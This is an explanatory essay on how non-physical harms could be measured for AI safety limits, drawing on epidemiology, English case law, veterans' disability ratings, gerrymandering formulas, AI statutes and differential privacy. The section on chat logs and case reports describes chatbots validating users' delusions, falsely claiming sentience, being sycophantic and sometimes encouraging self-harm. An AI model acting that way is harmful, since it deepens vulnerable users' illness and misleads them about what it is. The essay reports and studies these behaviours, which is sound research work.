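Nobody assigned the noise behind these curves at random, but some of the accepted evidence on bodily harm has the same weakness, so that alone is not a fair reason to reject them. WHO Europe's estimate that heart disease becomes 8 percent more common with each extra 10 dB of road noise comes from seven observational studies with 67,224 participants. WHO Europe rules out randomized trials of long-term noise because deliberately exposing people to a possible harm would be unethical.

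Fine particles in outdoor air are a better-known case. Laboratories can study a few hours' exposure, but not 15 years of breathing slightly dirty air. In *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities*, Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one.

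Epidemiologists often judge such evidence by nine considerations that the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*. Hill had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, even though no experiment had assigned people to smoke. He warned that none of the nine proves causation or is strictly required to infer it.

| Consideration | What it asks | Use for non-physical harm |
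|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? | Carries over |
| Consistency | Do other researchers find it elsewhere? | Carries over if they measure the same exposure |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | Weak, since depression has many causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Carries over, but gradual illness is hard to date |
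| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Needs a unit of exposure |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Carries over, but weakly |
| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the illness? | Carries over, but weakly |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | Carries over |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused similar harm? | Weak |

Hill used "biological gradient" to mean a dose-response relation. The gradient for smoking was impressive, because deaths from lung cancer rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked each day. But a gradient can also appear without any causal effect. Loneliness would rise with chatbot use, for example, if lonelier people used chatbots more. A gradient is strong evidence of causation only when the rival explanation wouldn't also produce one.

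### Deaths after job loss

Job loss reverses the pattern of noise annoyance, because a nonphysical cause can lead to death. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), the economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s with Social Security death records for 1980 to 2006. They focused on men who had worked for the same employer for years before losing their jobs.

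In the year after the job loss, these men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The effect then shrank quickly, but 20 years later the yearly risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If it stayed that high for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die one to one and a half years earlier.

Companies may get rid of sick workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter looked at men who left during mass layoffs, when a company has less room to choose. Failing companies might also have been unhealthier places to work. The two economists tested both explanations and concluded that neither accounted for the deaths. Men who lost more of their earnings also tended to have a larger rise in mortality.

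Studies in other countries broadly support the result, at least for men in the first few years. In *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009), Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie studied Swedish workers whose workplaces had closed. They found that men's death rate was 44 percent higher over the next four years, but they found no overall effect on women and no longer-run effect on men. Sweden has public health care, so losing employer health insurance can't be the whole explanation in Pennsylvania.

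In Denmark, a 2006 analysis of a tenth of the male population by Martin Browning and colleagues found that job loss had no effect on hospital stays for stress-related disease. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalization* (2012), by Browning and Eskil Heinesen, used records for the whole country and found more deaths after job loss, both overall and from circulatory disease and suicide.

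The job-loss studies come close to supplying all four ingredients. Officials can count lost jobs and earnings, researchers in several countries have repeated the analysis, deaths can be counted without a questionnaire, and larger losses are associated with more deaths. If 4 in 1,000 such men would normally die within a year, the Pennsylvania figures imply 20 to 40 extra deaths in the first year among 10,000 men who lose their jobs. A regulator could use this estimate when judging a system that would replace them. One severity table for AI harm equates 300 people out of work for a year with a single death. On the same assumptions, 300 of these men would suffer about 0.6 to 1.2 extra deaths in the first year alone, so equating their unemployment with one death leaves little to account for the income they lost.

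But the figures may not apply to layoffs caused by AI. The Pennsylvania men lost their jobs while much of the state's heavy industry was shrinking, and a translator who loses work gradually may be better or worse off than they were. Death counts also measure only part of the harm, since most people who lose their jobs don't die of it.

### What chat logs and case reports show

The most detailed observations on chatbots come from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. They defined 28 categories of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and used an AI model to label the messages.

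Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. The researchers confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9 percent. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

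The logs show that real chatbots have endorsed delusions and encouraged self-harm. They can also show the order of events, as Hill's temporality criterion requires. But Moore and colleagues left out logs that didn't seem to show delusions, so they can't tell how often a chatbot claims to be sentient and the user dismisses the claim. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The romance may have prolonged the conversations, or the most attached users may have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking.

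*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers more people in less detail. Its 185 accounts came through a support group's website, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide.

Relatives and friends reported loss of insight 38 percentage points more often than the people affected did, perhaps because people deep in a delusion often can't see it. The difference means that measured severity depends on who fills in the form. Pairs of clinicians who read the same account agreed only moderately on whether it described delusions, scoring 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

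Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made one of its models excessively sycophantic, and it introduced memory across conversations the same month. The timing suggests these changes may have contributed, but it could also reflect growing chatbot use and the fact that the support group began collecting accounts in August 2025.

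According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, psychiatrists Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening delusions. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their symptoms or ease loneliness.

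### Why cases don't make a curve

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about 7 patients in 10,000, but the risk of using a chatbot can't be calculated from these figures, because the doctors didn't routinely ask about chatbots and nobody knows how many of the patients used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that estimates of such use among patients are largely absent. The records are consistent with a risk of about 280 in 10,000, if only a quarter of the patients used chatbots and the notes recorded one harmed patient in ten. They are also consistent with a risk of 3.5 in 10,000, if all the patients used chatbots, the notes recorded every case, and half of the 38 would have got worse anyway.

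To calculate a risk, researchers need the number of people exposed as well as the number harmed. To find how much of the risk comes from the exposure, they also need the rate of harm among similar people who were not exposed. Case reports describe only people who were both exposed and harmed.

Very roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year. At that rate, some 225,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many would be talking to a chatbot at the time, some of them about their delusions. The 185 accounts could therefore come from a large effect that few people report, or from almost no effect.

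Doctors have sometimes identified a cause from a few cases. In 1961 they linked the drug thalidomide to babies born with severely shortened limbs, a defect otherwise so rare that a cluster of cases stood out. Delusions are too common for a cluster to stand out in this way. Of the 102 people with signs of delusions, 47 believed that an AI was conscious, but this doesn't show that a chatbot caused their illness, because delusions have long featured the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires.

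Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation* reviews such evidence and concludes that it can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Surveys of users provide comparison groups but often measure exposure badly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use is associated with mental health symptoms. But it describes problematic use as involving emotional dependency and withdrawal, so the exposure already includes part of the outcome. WHO Europe's reviewers excluded noise studies with a similar flaw, such as those that inferred people's past noise exposure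 from their hearing loss.

Reported cases still help researchers decide what to test. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht et al., 2025) turned 18 reported cases into 2,160 scenarios for simulated users.

### Linking usage to health records

To draw a dose-response curve, researchers would need to know what each person's chatbot wrote, for how long, and what happened to that person's health. AI companies have the chat records, and hospitals have much of the health data. With consent and strict privacy protection, researchers could link the two and compare the rate of new illness at different levels of exposure. They could use Moore and colleagues' categories to measure the dose, for instance by counting the replies each week that endorse an implausible belief.

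Linked data would not remove the bias that arises because lonely or ill people choose to use chatbots more. But a company sometimes changes a model for everyone at once, much as a factory closure takes away the jobs of healthy and sick workers alike. If an update made a chatbot more sycophantic for half its users a month before the rest, researchers could compare the two halves. Among 10 million users, about 208 would normally develop a psychotic illness in a month, so a 20 percent rise would add about 42 cases, enough to distinguish from chance. Among 1 million users, it would add about four, which would be too few. An effect that took longer than a month to appear would require a longer delay before the second half received the update.

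Errors in measuring the dose would also tend to flatten the dose-response curve, as WHO Europe notes about noise, and a curve that is too flat makes high doses look safer than they are. When Moore and colleagues checked the 133 messages that their AI model had flagged as violent thoughts, only 82 were. The curve would also become outdated quickly. The decibel has not changed since 1969, but 81 percent of the conversations in the 19 logs were with a single OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and a limit based on it might not suit later models.

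The companies currently decide who sees the usage data. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, says they treat it as commercially sensitive. Reiter wants governments to make the companies report safety problems formally and to make it easy for users to report them too. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities. They want these records to include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, because such cases could help identify risk factors and early warning signs.

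## Courts, statutes and voting formulas

Judges and lawmakers have to deal with non-physical harm whether or not anyone has a dose-response curve for it. They have usually set a threshold, and the record of how well those thresholds have worked is longer than any in AI research.

### When illness of the mind is bodily harm

English prosecutors still charge assaults under the Offences against the Person Act 1861, which relies on the phrase "bodily harm". The act grades offenses roughly as the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades injuries. Assault causing actual bodily harm and inflicting grievous (really serious) bodily harm each carry up to five years in prison, and causing grievous bodily harm on purpose can carry a life sentence.

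A case about a missing engagement ring raised the question of whether "actual bodily harm" includes harm to the mind. In 1991 a London household suspected its lodger, a French student, of stealing the ring. The owner's fiancé questioned him aggressively and locked him in his second-floor room. The student fell and broke his wrist while trying to climb out on knotted bedsheets. He also said that the fiancé had hit him, which the fiancé denied. The prosecution told the jury that even if nobody had hit the student, his terror was itself actual bodily harm, and the jury convicted the fiancé.

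In *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction but held that bodily harm can include psychiatric injury, because the body includes the nervous system and the brain. Fear, distress and panic are not injuries, nor is any other state of mind unless it is evidence of an identifiable clinical condition. If the defense disputes the condition, the prosecution must prove it with expert evidence. The judges also noted that simple assault already includes making someone fear immediate violence, so counting that fear as an injury would leave little difference between simple assault and the more serious offense.

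In *Regina v. Burstow, Regina v. Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, adopted the rule that a recognizable psychiatric illness can be bodily harm. One defendant had made repeated silent phone calls to three women, mostly at night. The other had spent months following, calling and photographing a woman who had ended their relationship, and she had developed severe depression. Lord Steyn, who gave a leading speech, acknowledged that psychiatry is imperfectly understood and left it to psychiatrists to say where illness begins. He also held that judges should read the 1861 act in the light of current science. The meaning of "bodily harm" can therefore widen over time, as other concepts of harm have, but only as fast as psychiatrists recognize new illnesses.

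The rule doesn't require a unit of exposure, because a psychiatrist examines the woman after the event and the jury decides whether she is ill and whether the man caused it. A verifier would need to know in advance how likely a given number of silent calls is to make someone ill, which the judges did not have to estimate.

Requiring a diagnosis sets a clear threshold, but experts can disagree about whether a person meets it. The Court of Appeal's *R v D* (2006) concerned a woman who killed herself in 2005. Her diary and relatives described years of abuse, mostly psychological, by her husband, whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter and inflicting grievous bodily harm. Three experts who had never met her studied the records. One psychiatrist diagnosed a depressive disorder, and another found no identifiable psychiatric illness. A clinical psychologist found "psychological injury" with features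 of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but not enough of either for a diagnosis.

Because of this disagreement, the prosecution conceded that no jury could be sure she had been ill, and argued that psychological injury should be enough. The judges rejected this argument because they were bound by the earlier decisions and thought a looser rule would bring uncertainty and more conflicts between experts. The husband was acquitted without a trial. The judges added that the case would have gone ahead, subject to arguments about causation, if the prosecution had relied only on the psychiatrist who diagnosed depression.

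In another case from the same period, judges held that a man who cut off his former girlfriend's ponytail could be guilty of causing actual bodily harm, since hair is part of the body. Critics have questioned why cutting off hair can count when years of abuse without a diagnosis can't. In 2015, Parliament created a separate offense of controlling or coercive behavior, which requires no diagnosis. It covers conduct toward a partner or relative that causes serious alarm or distress with a substantial effect on the victim's daily life.

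Crimeline's *Chall & Others* summarizes five appeals from 2019 about whether a judge needs expert evidence to find at sentencing that a victim suffered "severe psychological harm", which can lengthen the sentence. The court held that the judge often doesn't, and can rely on the victim's own statement. An English victim may therefore need a psychiatrist to establish bodily harm, even when a judge could find severe psychological harm without one.

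### Veterans' ratings

English criminal law mostly asks whether an injury exists. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also has to say how bad it is, because it pays veterans according to how disabled their service has left them. In the 2024 fiscal year it paid more than $152 billion to almost six million people. For nearly all mental disorders it uses one table, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Schedule of ratings—Mental disorders* sets out. In shortened form:

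| Rating | Effect on work and social life |
|---|---|
| 0% | A diagnosis, but symptoms neither interfere with functioning nor require continuous medication |
| 10% | Mild or passing symptoms that reduce efficiency only under significant stress, or symptoms that medication controls |
| 30% | Occasional drops in efficiency and spells of being unable to do tasks |
| 50% | Reduced reliability and productivity |
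| 70% | Deficiencies in most areas, such as work, family, judgment or mood |
| 100% | Total impairment |

Several features make this workable. A veteran must first have a diagnosis from the American Psychiatric Association's manual. Each step has a list of typical symptoms, a few of which can be counted. For example, panic attacks once a week or less point to 30 percent, and more frequent ones to 50 percent. According to *Proposed Changes to the Department of Veterans Affairs Disability Rating Rubric*, the symptom with the highest percentage usually decides the rating.

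Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) staff rate disabilities partly with software. They enter details of a disability and a calculator returns a percentage, which they can override if they give a reason, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026). The inspectors judged that all overrides of this calculator in mid-2024 were warranted. They also examined overrides of two other kinds of warning, such as the one against rating the same symptoms twice, and found 37 percent of those unwarranted or badly justified. The department had never published guidance on what counts as a good reason.

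The ratings can also be checked against earnings, because Congress requires them to reflect, as far as practicable, the average loss of earning capacity that a disability causes. Two studies in 2007 and 2008 compared payments with veterans' earnings, and both found that payments to veterans with mental disorders were generally too low. This resembles checking a head-injury curve against real crashes. The severity tables for AI have no comparable check.

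### How far raters agree

Raters agree moderately well on whether someone has a psychiatric disorder. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies in which different raters diagnosed the same patients. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 0.70 for psychotic disorders, 0.65 for anxiety disorders and 0.60 for PTSD, the lowest.

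Agreement on how disabled someone is seems to be worse. In the two experiments in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, trained psychiatrists watched recordings of the same structured interviews and estimated, from 0 to 100 percent, how much each patient could work. The reliability of their estimates was 0.43 in one experiment and 0.44 in the other, which means, roughly, that less than half of the variation came from differences between patients. The rest came from the psychiatrists and from chance.

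The outcome of a veteran's PTSD claim varies with the examiner. *PTSD Disability Examination Reports* (Meisler and Gianoli, 2022) compared 113 first examinations for PTSD in New England. Veterans examined by outside contractors received an average rating of 46.8 percent, against 33.5 percent for those examined by the department's own staff. Contractors put 31 percent of veterans in the two most severe categories, compared with 12 percent for staff. The two groups were similar in age, service and type of trauma, but they were not assigned to examiners at random, so the contractors may have seen more severe cases. A separate analysis, *Consideration of substance use in compensation and pension examinations*, found that the identity of the examiner accounted for 16 percent of the variation in whether veterans won their PTSD claims.

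Prescribing the assessment method helps, as it does in crash dummy tests. In a trial with 33 examiners and 384 veterans, some examiners used a standard interview and others worked as usual. The standard interview nearly eliminated variation between examiners, and 85 percent of diagnostic assessments were complete with it, compared with 30 percent without it. But the psychiatrists who estimated work capacity also had a structured method and still disagreed. Structure may help more in determining whether a disorder is present than in judging how much it limits someone.

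The choice of formula also affects the rating. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Notice of Pertinent and Significant Authority* (2023), a court filing, reproduces a replacement formula that the department proposed in 2022. Examiners would score thinking, relationships, completing tasks, getting around and self-care from 0 to 4, depending on how severe the difficulties are and whether they occur at least 25 percent of the time. A 4 in any area would give a rating of 100 percent, a 3 in one area 70 percent, and a 2 in one area 50 percent.

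A veteran might have panic attacks twice a week that cause moderate trouble with getting around about a tenth of the time and no other difficulties. The current table suggests a 50 percent rating for her. Under the proposal, she would score 1 in a single area and get the minimum rating of 10 percent. Other veterans would gain, since total impairment in one area would be enough for a 100 percent rating. The average rating rose when the department tested the formula on 100 veterans. The current table was still in force as of July 2026.

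The Department of Veterans Affairs also has to choose a baseline for its ratings. If a drug stops a veteran's nightmares, the department could rate him as he is or as he would be without the drug. The department had argued for years that it should rate veterans as they are on their medication. On February 17, 2026, it issued a rule on how medication affects ratings, *Evaluative Rating* (2026), which it withdrew later that month in *Rescission of Interim Final Rule, Evaluative Rating* (2026). For a limit on harm from a chatbot, the same choice would decide whether a user whose depression responds to treatment counts as unharmed.

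A safety specification could use this table to set h at a rating of 50 percent, which would mean more to most people than a questionnaire score. The developer would still have to estimate the probability that a chatbot brings someone to that level, and because raters differ this much, that estimate could depend heavily on who examined the users.

### Wasted votes

Political harm also has a formula, which reached the US Supreme Court. Gerrymandering means drawing voting districts to favor one party. The mapmaker packs some of the other party's voters into a few districts, which that party wins by a huge margin, and spreads the rest over districts that it narrowly loses.

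Stephanopoulos and McGhee's *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap* (2015) proposed a way to measure partisan gerrymandering. It counts a vote as wasted if it goes to a losing candidate or if the winner didn't need it. Ballotpedia's *Efficiency gap* specifies that the winner's wasted votes are those above 50 percent. The efficiency gap is one party's wasted votes minus the other's, divided by all the votes.

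In a hypothetical state with five districts of 100 voters each, Party A wins three districts by 55 to 45 and loses two by 20 to 80.

| | A's votes | B's votes | A's wasted votes | B's wasted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each district that A wins | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Each district that A loses | 20 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| All five districts | 205 | 295 | 55 | 195 |

The gap is (195 − 55) / 500 = 28 percent in A's favor. A has won 60 percent of the seats with 41 percent of the votes. If turnout is the same everywhere, there is a shortcut:

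efficiency gap = (seat share − 50%) − 2 × (vote share − 50%)

For A this gives 10 − 2 × (−9) = 28 again. Anyone with the election results will get the same answer, whereas psychiatrists do not reliably agree when they assess work capacity.

Stephanopoulos and McGhee proposed that courts presume a map unlawful if its efficiency gap exceeded a threshold, 8 percent for state legislatures, unless the state could justify the gap, for instance by its political geography. They had designed the measure with the Supreme Court in mind. As *A formula goes to court* (2017) recounts, Justice Anthony Kennedy had left open the possibility of a workable standard, and scholars had spent ten years looking for one that might convince him.

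The shortcut formula assumes that each extra percentage point of the vote should bring two extra percentage points of the seats. American elections tend to work roughly that way, but it isn't an obvious definition of fairness. A party with 60 percent of the votes and 60 percent of the seats has a gap of 10 percent against it, so a perfectly proportional result would exceed the threshold. A party that turns 59 percent of the votes into 75 percent of the seats has a gap of 7 percent and would stay under it.

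A few votes in a close race can change the efficiency gap sharply. The Brennan Center's *How the Efficiency Gap Works* gives an example in which Democrats win 55 percent of the votes but only two of five seats, a gap of 20 percent against them. If two voters had switched sides in a district that Democrats lost by 49 votes to 51, Democrats would have won three seats and the gap would have been 0.8 percent. Predicting the gap therefore requires a good model of how people will vote as well as a map.

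### What the Supreme Court did with the formula

In Wisconsin in 2012, Republicans won 60 of the 99 seats in the State Assembly with 48.6 percent of the vote, an efficiency gap of about 13 percent. In November 2016 a federal court struck down the map, relying partly on that measure. It was the first ruling in 30 years against a legislative map as a partisan gerrymander.

The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *Gill v. Whitford* (2018) without deciding whether the map was lawful. A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury of her own. The efficiency gap compares wasted votes across a whole state, as Finneran notes in *Filling the Gap in the Efficiency Gap* (2019), and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it measures the effect on the fortunes of parties, not of individual voters. The lead plaintiff, William Whitford, lived in heavily Democratic Madison, where his district would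 have elected a Democrat under practically any map. The formula measured the harm but did not identify anyone who had suffered it. A specification for political harm could have the same problem, since the loss may fall on an electorate rather than on any particular voter.

A year later, in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the Court held by five votes to four that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. North Carolina's map had given Republicans 10 of 13 seats in Congress with 53 percent of the vote, and its gap was about 21 percent by the shortcut. Roberts accepted that such maps can lead to results that reasonably seem unjust. But he found no legal standard for choosing between different ideas of fairness, such as proportional seats, more competitive districts or keeping communities together, or for saying how much partisanship is too much.

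Justice Elena Kagan's dissent used a different baseline. An expert had programmed a computer to draw 3,000 maps that followed North Carolina's own criteria, apart from partisan advantage. Every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map, and 77 percent would have elected three or four more. Unlike the efficiency gap, this comparison accounts for where people live. It also doesn't require anyone to define a fair share of seats, only to accept that a map shouldn't lie far outside the range that neutral rules produce. The majority objected that judges would still have to decide how far was too far. Regulators faced the same question when they set the limit of 700 on the Head Injury Criterion, but the majority thought unelected judges had no authority to set a limit for electoral maps.

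The dispute has since moved to the states. In February 2022 North Carolina's supreme court struck down new maps under the state constitution and suggested that a gap below 7 percent could help show that a map was lawful. Elections that November changed the court's majority, and in April 2023 the court reversed itself and held that it could not hear such claims either. Wisconsin's supreme court threw out the state's legislative maps in December 2023 on a much simpler ground. The state constitution requires districts to be contiguous (in one piece), and 50 of the 99 Assembly districts were not. Since 2018, Michigan's constitution has required an independent commission to check its maps with accepted measures of partisan fairness.

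Elsewhere, mapmakers have faced little risk from federal courts on this point. Texas redrew its congressional districts in August 2025 to gain Republicans up to five seats, and in November Californians approved a map meant to gain Democrats up to five.

### Experts or counts

A gap in seats is only a small part of political harm. Political scientists disagree about whether to trust broader measures. The best known come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks several experts on each country to grade matters such as press freedom or harassment of the opposition, mostly on ordinal scales. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are stricter than others and combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1. V-Dem's reports describe a marked decline in democracy worldwide over the past decade or more.

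In a 2024 article, the American political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether democracy has declined worldwide as much as expert ratings suggest. They looked at indicators that don't rest on expert judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, by how much they win, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are killed or jailed. On average, these had changed little in the previous decade. One possible explanation is that the world's democracies haven't declined much overall and the experts have become more pessimistic.

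V-Dem's researchers replied that they had looked for signs of growing pessimism and found little. They also argued that the countable indicators miss how modern autocrats work. A ruler who has friendly businessmen buy the newspapers doesn't need to jail journalists, and one who controls television can win elections without stuffing ballot boxes. Little and Meng don't deny that some countries have become much less democratic.

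An expert who is always strict is easy to correct for because she grades every country low. But if most experts become stricter in the same years, the effect looks much like a real decline. Counts avoid that problem, though a government can keep them looking good while the harm goes on, an example of Goodhart's law. If an AI system is accused of weakening a democracy, the choice of measure could determine whether a decline is found at all.

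### What AI laws count as harm

American state legislatures have defined harm from AI numerically, while the European Union and Canada have defined it in words.

| Law | Harm it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Since amended; takes effect in January 2027 |
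| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative systems | "Significant harm" to a person or group | In force since February 2025 |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual | Lapsed in January 2025 |

California's law applies to the developers of the most powerful models. A catastrophic risk under it must also involve a model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's.

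These definitions cover one kind of non-physical harm, financial loss. If an AI system stole more than $1 billion, the loss would count even if nobody was hurt. If a companion chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the deaths would probably not count, because they weren't a single incident and the chatbot did none of the listed things. The minister's fake video and a purge of eligible voters would not count either, however many people they affected.

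The thresholds also imply a dollar value for each death or serious injury. California treats 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million each, and New York's original text implied $10 million. These values differ by a factor of two, which is less than the disagreement among the severity tables that researchers have drawn up for AI.

California's law fixes the harm threshold h in P(H > h) ≤ p, but not the probability p. It uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" instead of a number. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't cap the risk.

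The EU's AI Act is wider and vaguer. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The formal definitions of harm also compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. The act's preamble mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests in particular.

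In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the ban. They divide harm into physical, psychological, and financial or economic, and note that these can occur together. Authorities should judge whether harm is significant by its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the victims are. These factors are sensible and would cover the 60 suicides, but they have no numbers or weights, and the guidelines aren't binding. One national authority might find that the woman who left her job on a chatbot's advice suffered significant harm, while another might not. The word "appreciably" in the ban is as open to interpretation as "substantially" in one developer's own threshold for manipulation.

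Another part of the act avoids the problem of degree. It requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. An auditor would check whether a system broke a rule, such as a ban on discrimination, without first measuring how much anyone suffered. This yes-or-no outcome fits a probability limit quite well if the rule is clear.

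Canada's bill explicitly included psychological harm. In parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, one witness objected that "there's no calibration for what harm is really defined as", and no test for it either. The witness suggested a test of material harm, which would at least have excluded trivial cases. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so it is not known how regulators would have applied it.

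In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) count an AI risk as intolerable if it could seriously endanger the public, damage human rights, deepen inequality, cause heavy economic losses or change a society's values and norms in unwelcome ways. Their first draft, a few months earlier, covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. They widened it after workshops and feedback because they came to think that the slow, cumulative effects of AI in important fields were most likely to do damage. They don't recommend a standard severity scale or definite estimates of likelihood, and they don't say who would decide whether a change in values is unwelcome.

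Courts can make a vague term in a statute more precise. In 1861, "bodily harm" had no test for mental injury, and English judges later supplied one through cases involving a student who was locked up, a caller who stayed silent and a woman's diary. The EU's courts may do the same for "significant harm" as cases reach them, but companies that must decide now whether their chatbots are lawful have hardly any such rulings to guide them.

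## Differential privacy: a proved limit on a non-physical harm

Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, sets an exact limit on one kind of non-physical harm. It limits how much anyone can learn about a person because her data went into a published statistic. Engineers can prove that a program respects this limit, whereas the EU's courts may need years to settle what "significant harm" means. Differential privacy is the strongest counterexample to the view that only bodily harm can be formalized.

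If an employer learns that a woman is being treated for depression, she may lose a promotion even though nobody has touched her. Removing names from medical data doesn't reliably prevent such disclosures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its 2023 draft guidelines on differential privacy. In 1997, Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a database without names by matching gender, postal code and birth date with public voter rolls. Those three details are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans.

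### Adding noise to a count

Suppose a company with 200 employees wants to publish how many of them are being treated for depression. The true number is 12. A manager already knows the status of every employee except Anna, and 11 of the others are in treatment. If the company publishes 12, the manager learns that Anna is in treatment too.

Differential privacy requires the published number to be partly random. A program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

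Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and ε is a positive number that the publisher chooses. When ε is small, every output is almost equally likely with or without Anna's data.

For a count, the standard method is the Laplace mechanism:

1. Work out how much one person can change the answer. For a count, this is 1.
2. Draw a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. Numbers near zero are the most likely, and the probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from zero.
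3. Add the random number to the true count and publish the sum.

Say the company uses an ε of 1 and publishes 14.3. If Anna is in treatment, the true count is 12 and the noise was 2.3. If she isn't, the true count is 11 and the noise was 3.3. Noise of 2.3 is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as noise of 3.3, so the manager has some evidence that she is in treatment. Whatever number is published, the noise under the two explanations differs by 1, so its distance from zero differs by at most 1. This proves that no published number could give stronger evidence from a single count.

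The noise makes the published number less accurate. The number is within 3/ε of the true one 95 percent of the time, or within 3 at an ε of 1 and within 30 at an ε of 0.1. An error of 30 would make the company's figure useless but would hardly matter for a city with 40,000 patients, so the protection reduces the usefulness of data most for small groups.

If the company published a fresh noisy count every week, the manager could average the 52 numbers, and most of the noise would cancel out. The definition accounts for this. Each release multiplies the manager's odds by at most e^ε, so the factors multiply and the values of ε add up:

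ε (total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

NIST's draft gives the example of ten analyses at an ε of 0.1 each, which together use up a "privacy budget" of 1. The 52 weekly counts at an ε of 1 each would use up 52, which amounts to no protection. This rule for adding up doses follows from the definition of differential privacy, whereas researchers studying AI companions have no rule for combining the strength of conversations with their number. The total is an upper limit, and the real loss of privacy can be smaller.

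### What ε means for an attacker

Expressing the manager's belief, p, as odds, p / (1 − p), shows how much protection an ε gives. If the manager thought there was a 1 percent chance that Anna was in treatment, the odds were 1 to 99. At an ε of 1, one release can raise them to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7 percent. At an ε of 10, it can raise them as high as about 22,026 to 99, or 99.6 percent.

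| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | × 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 10 | × 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

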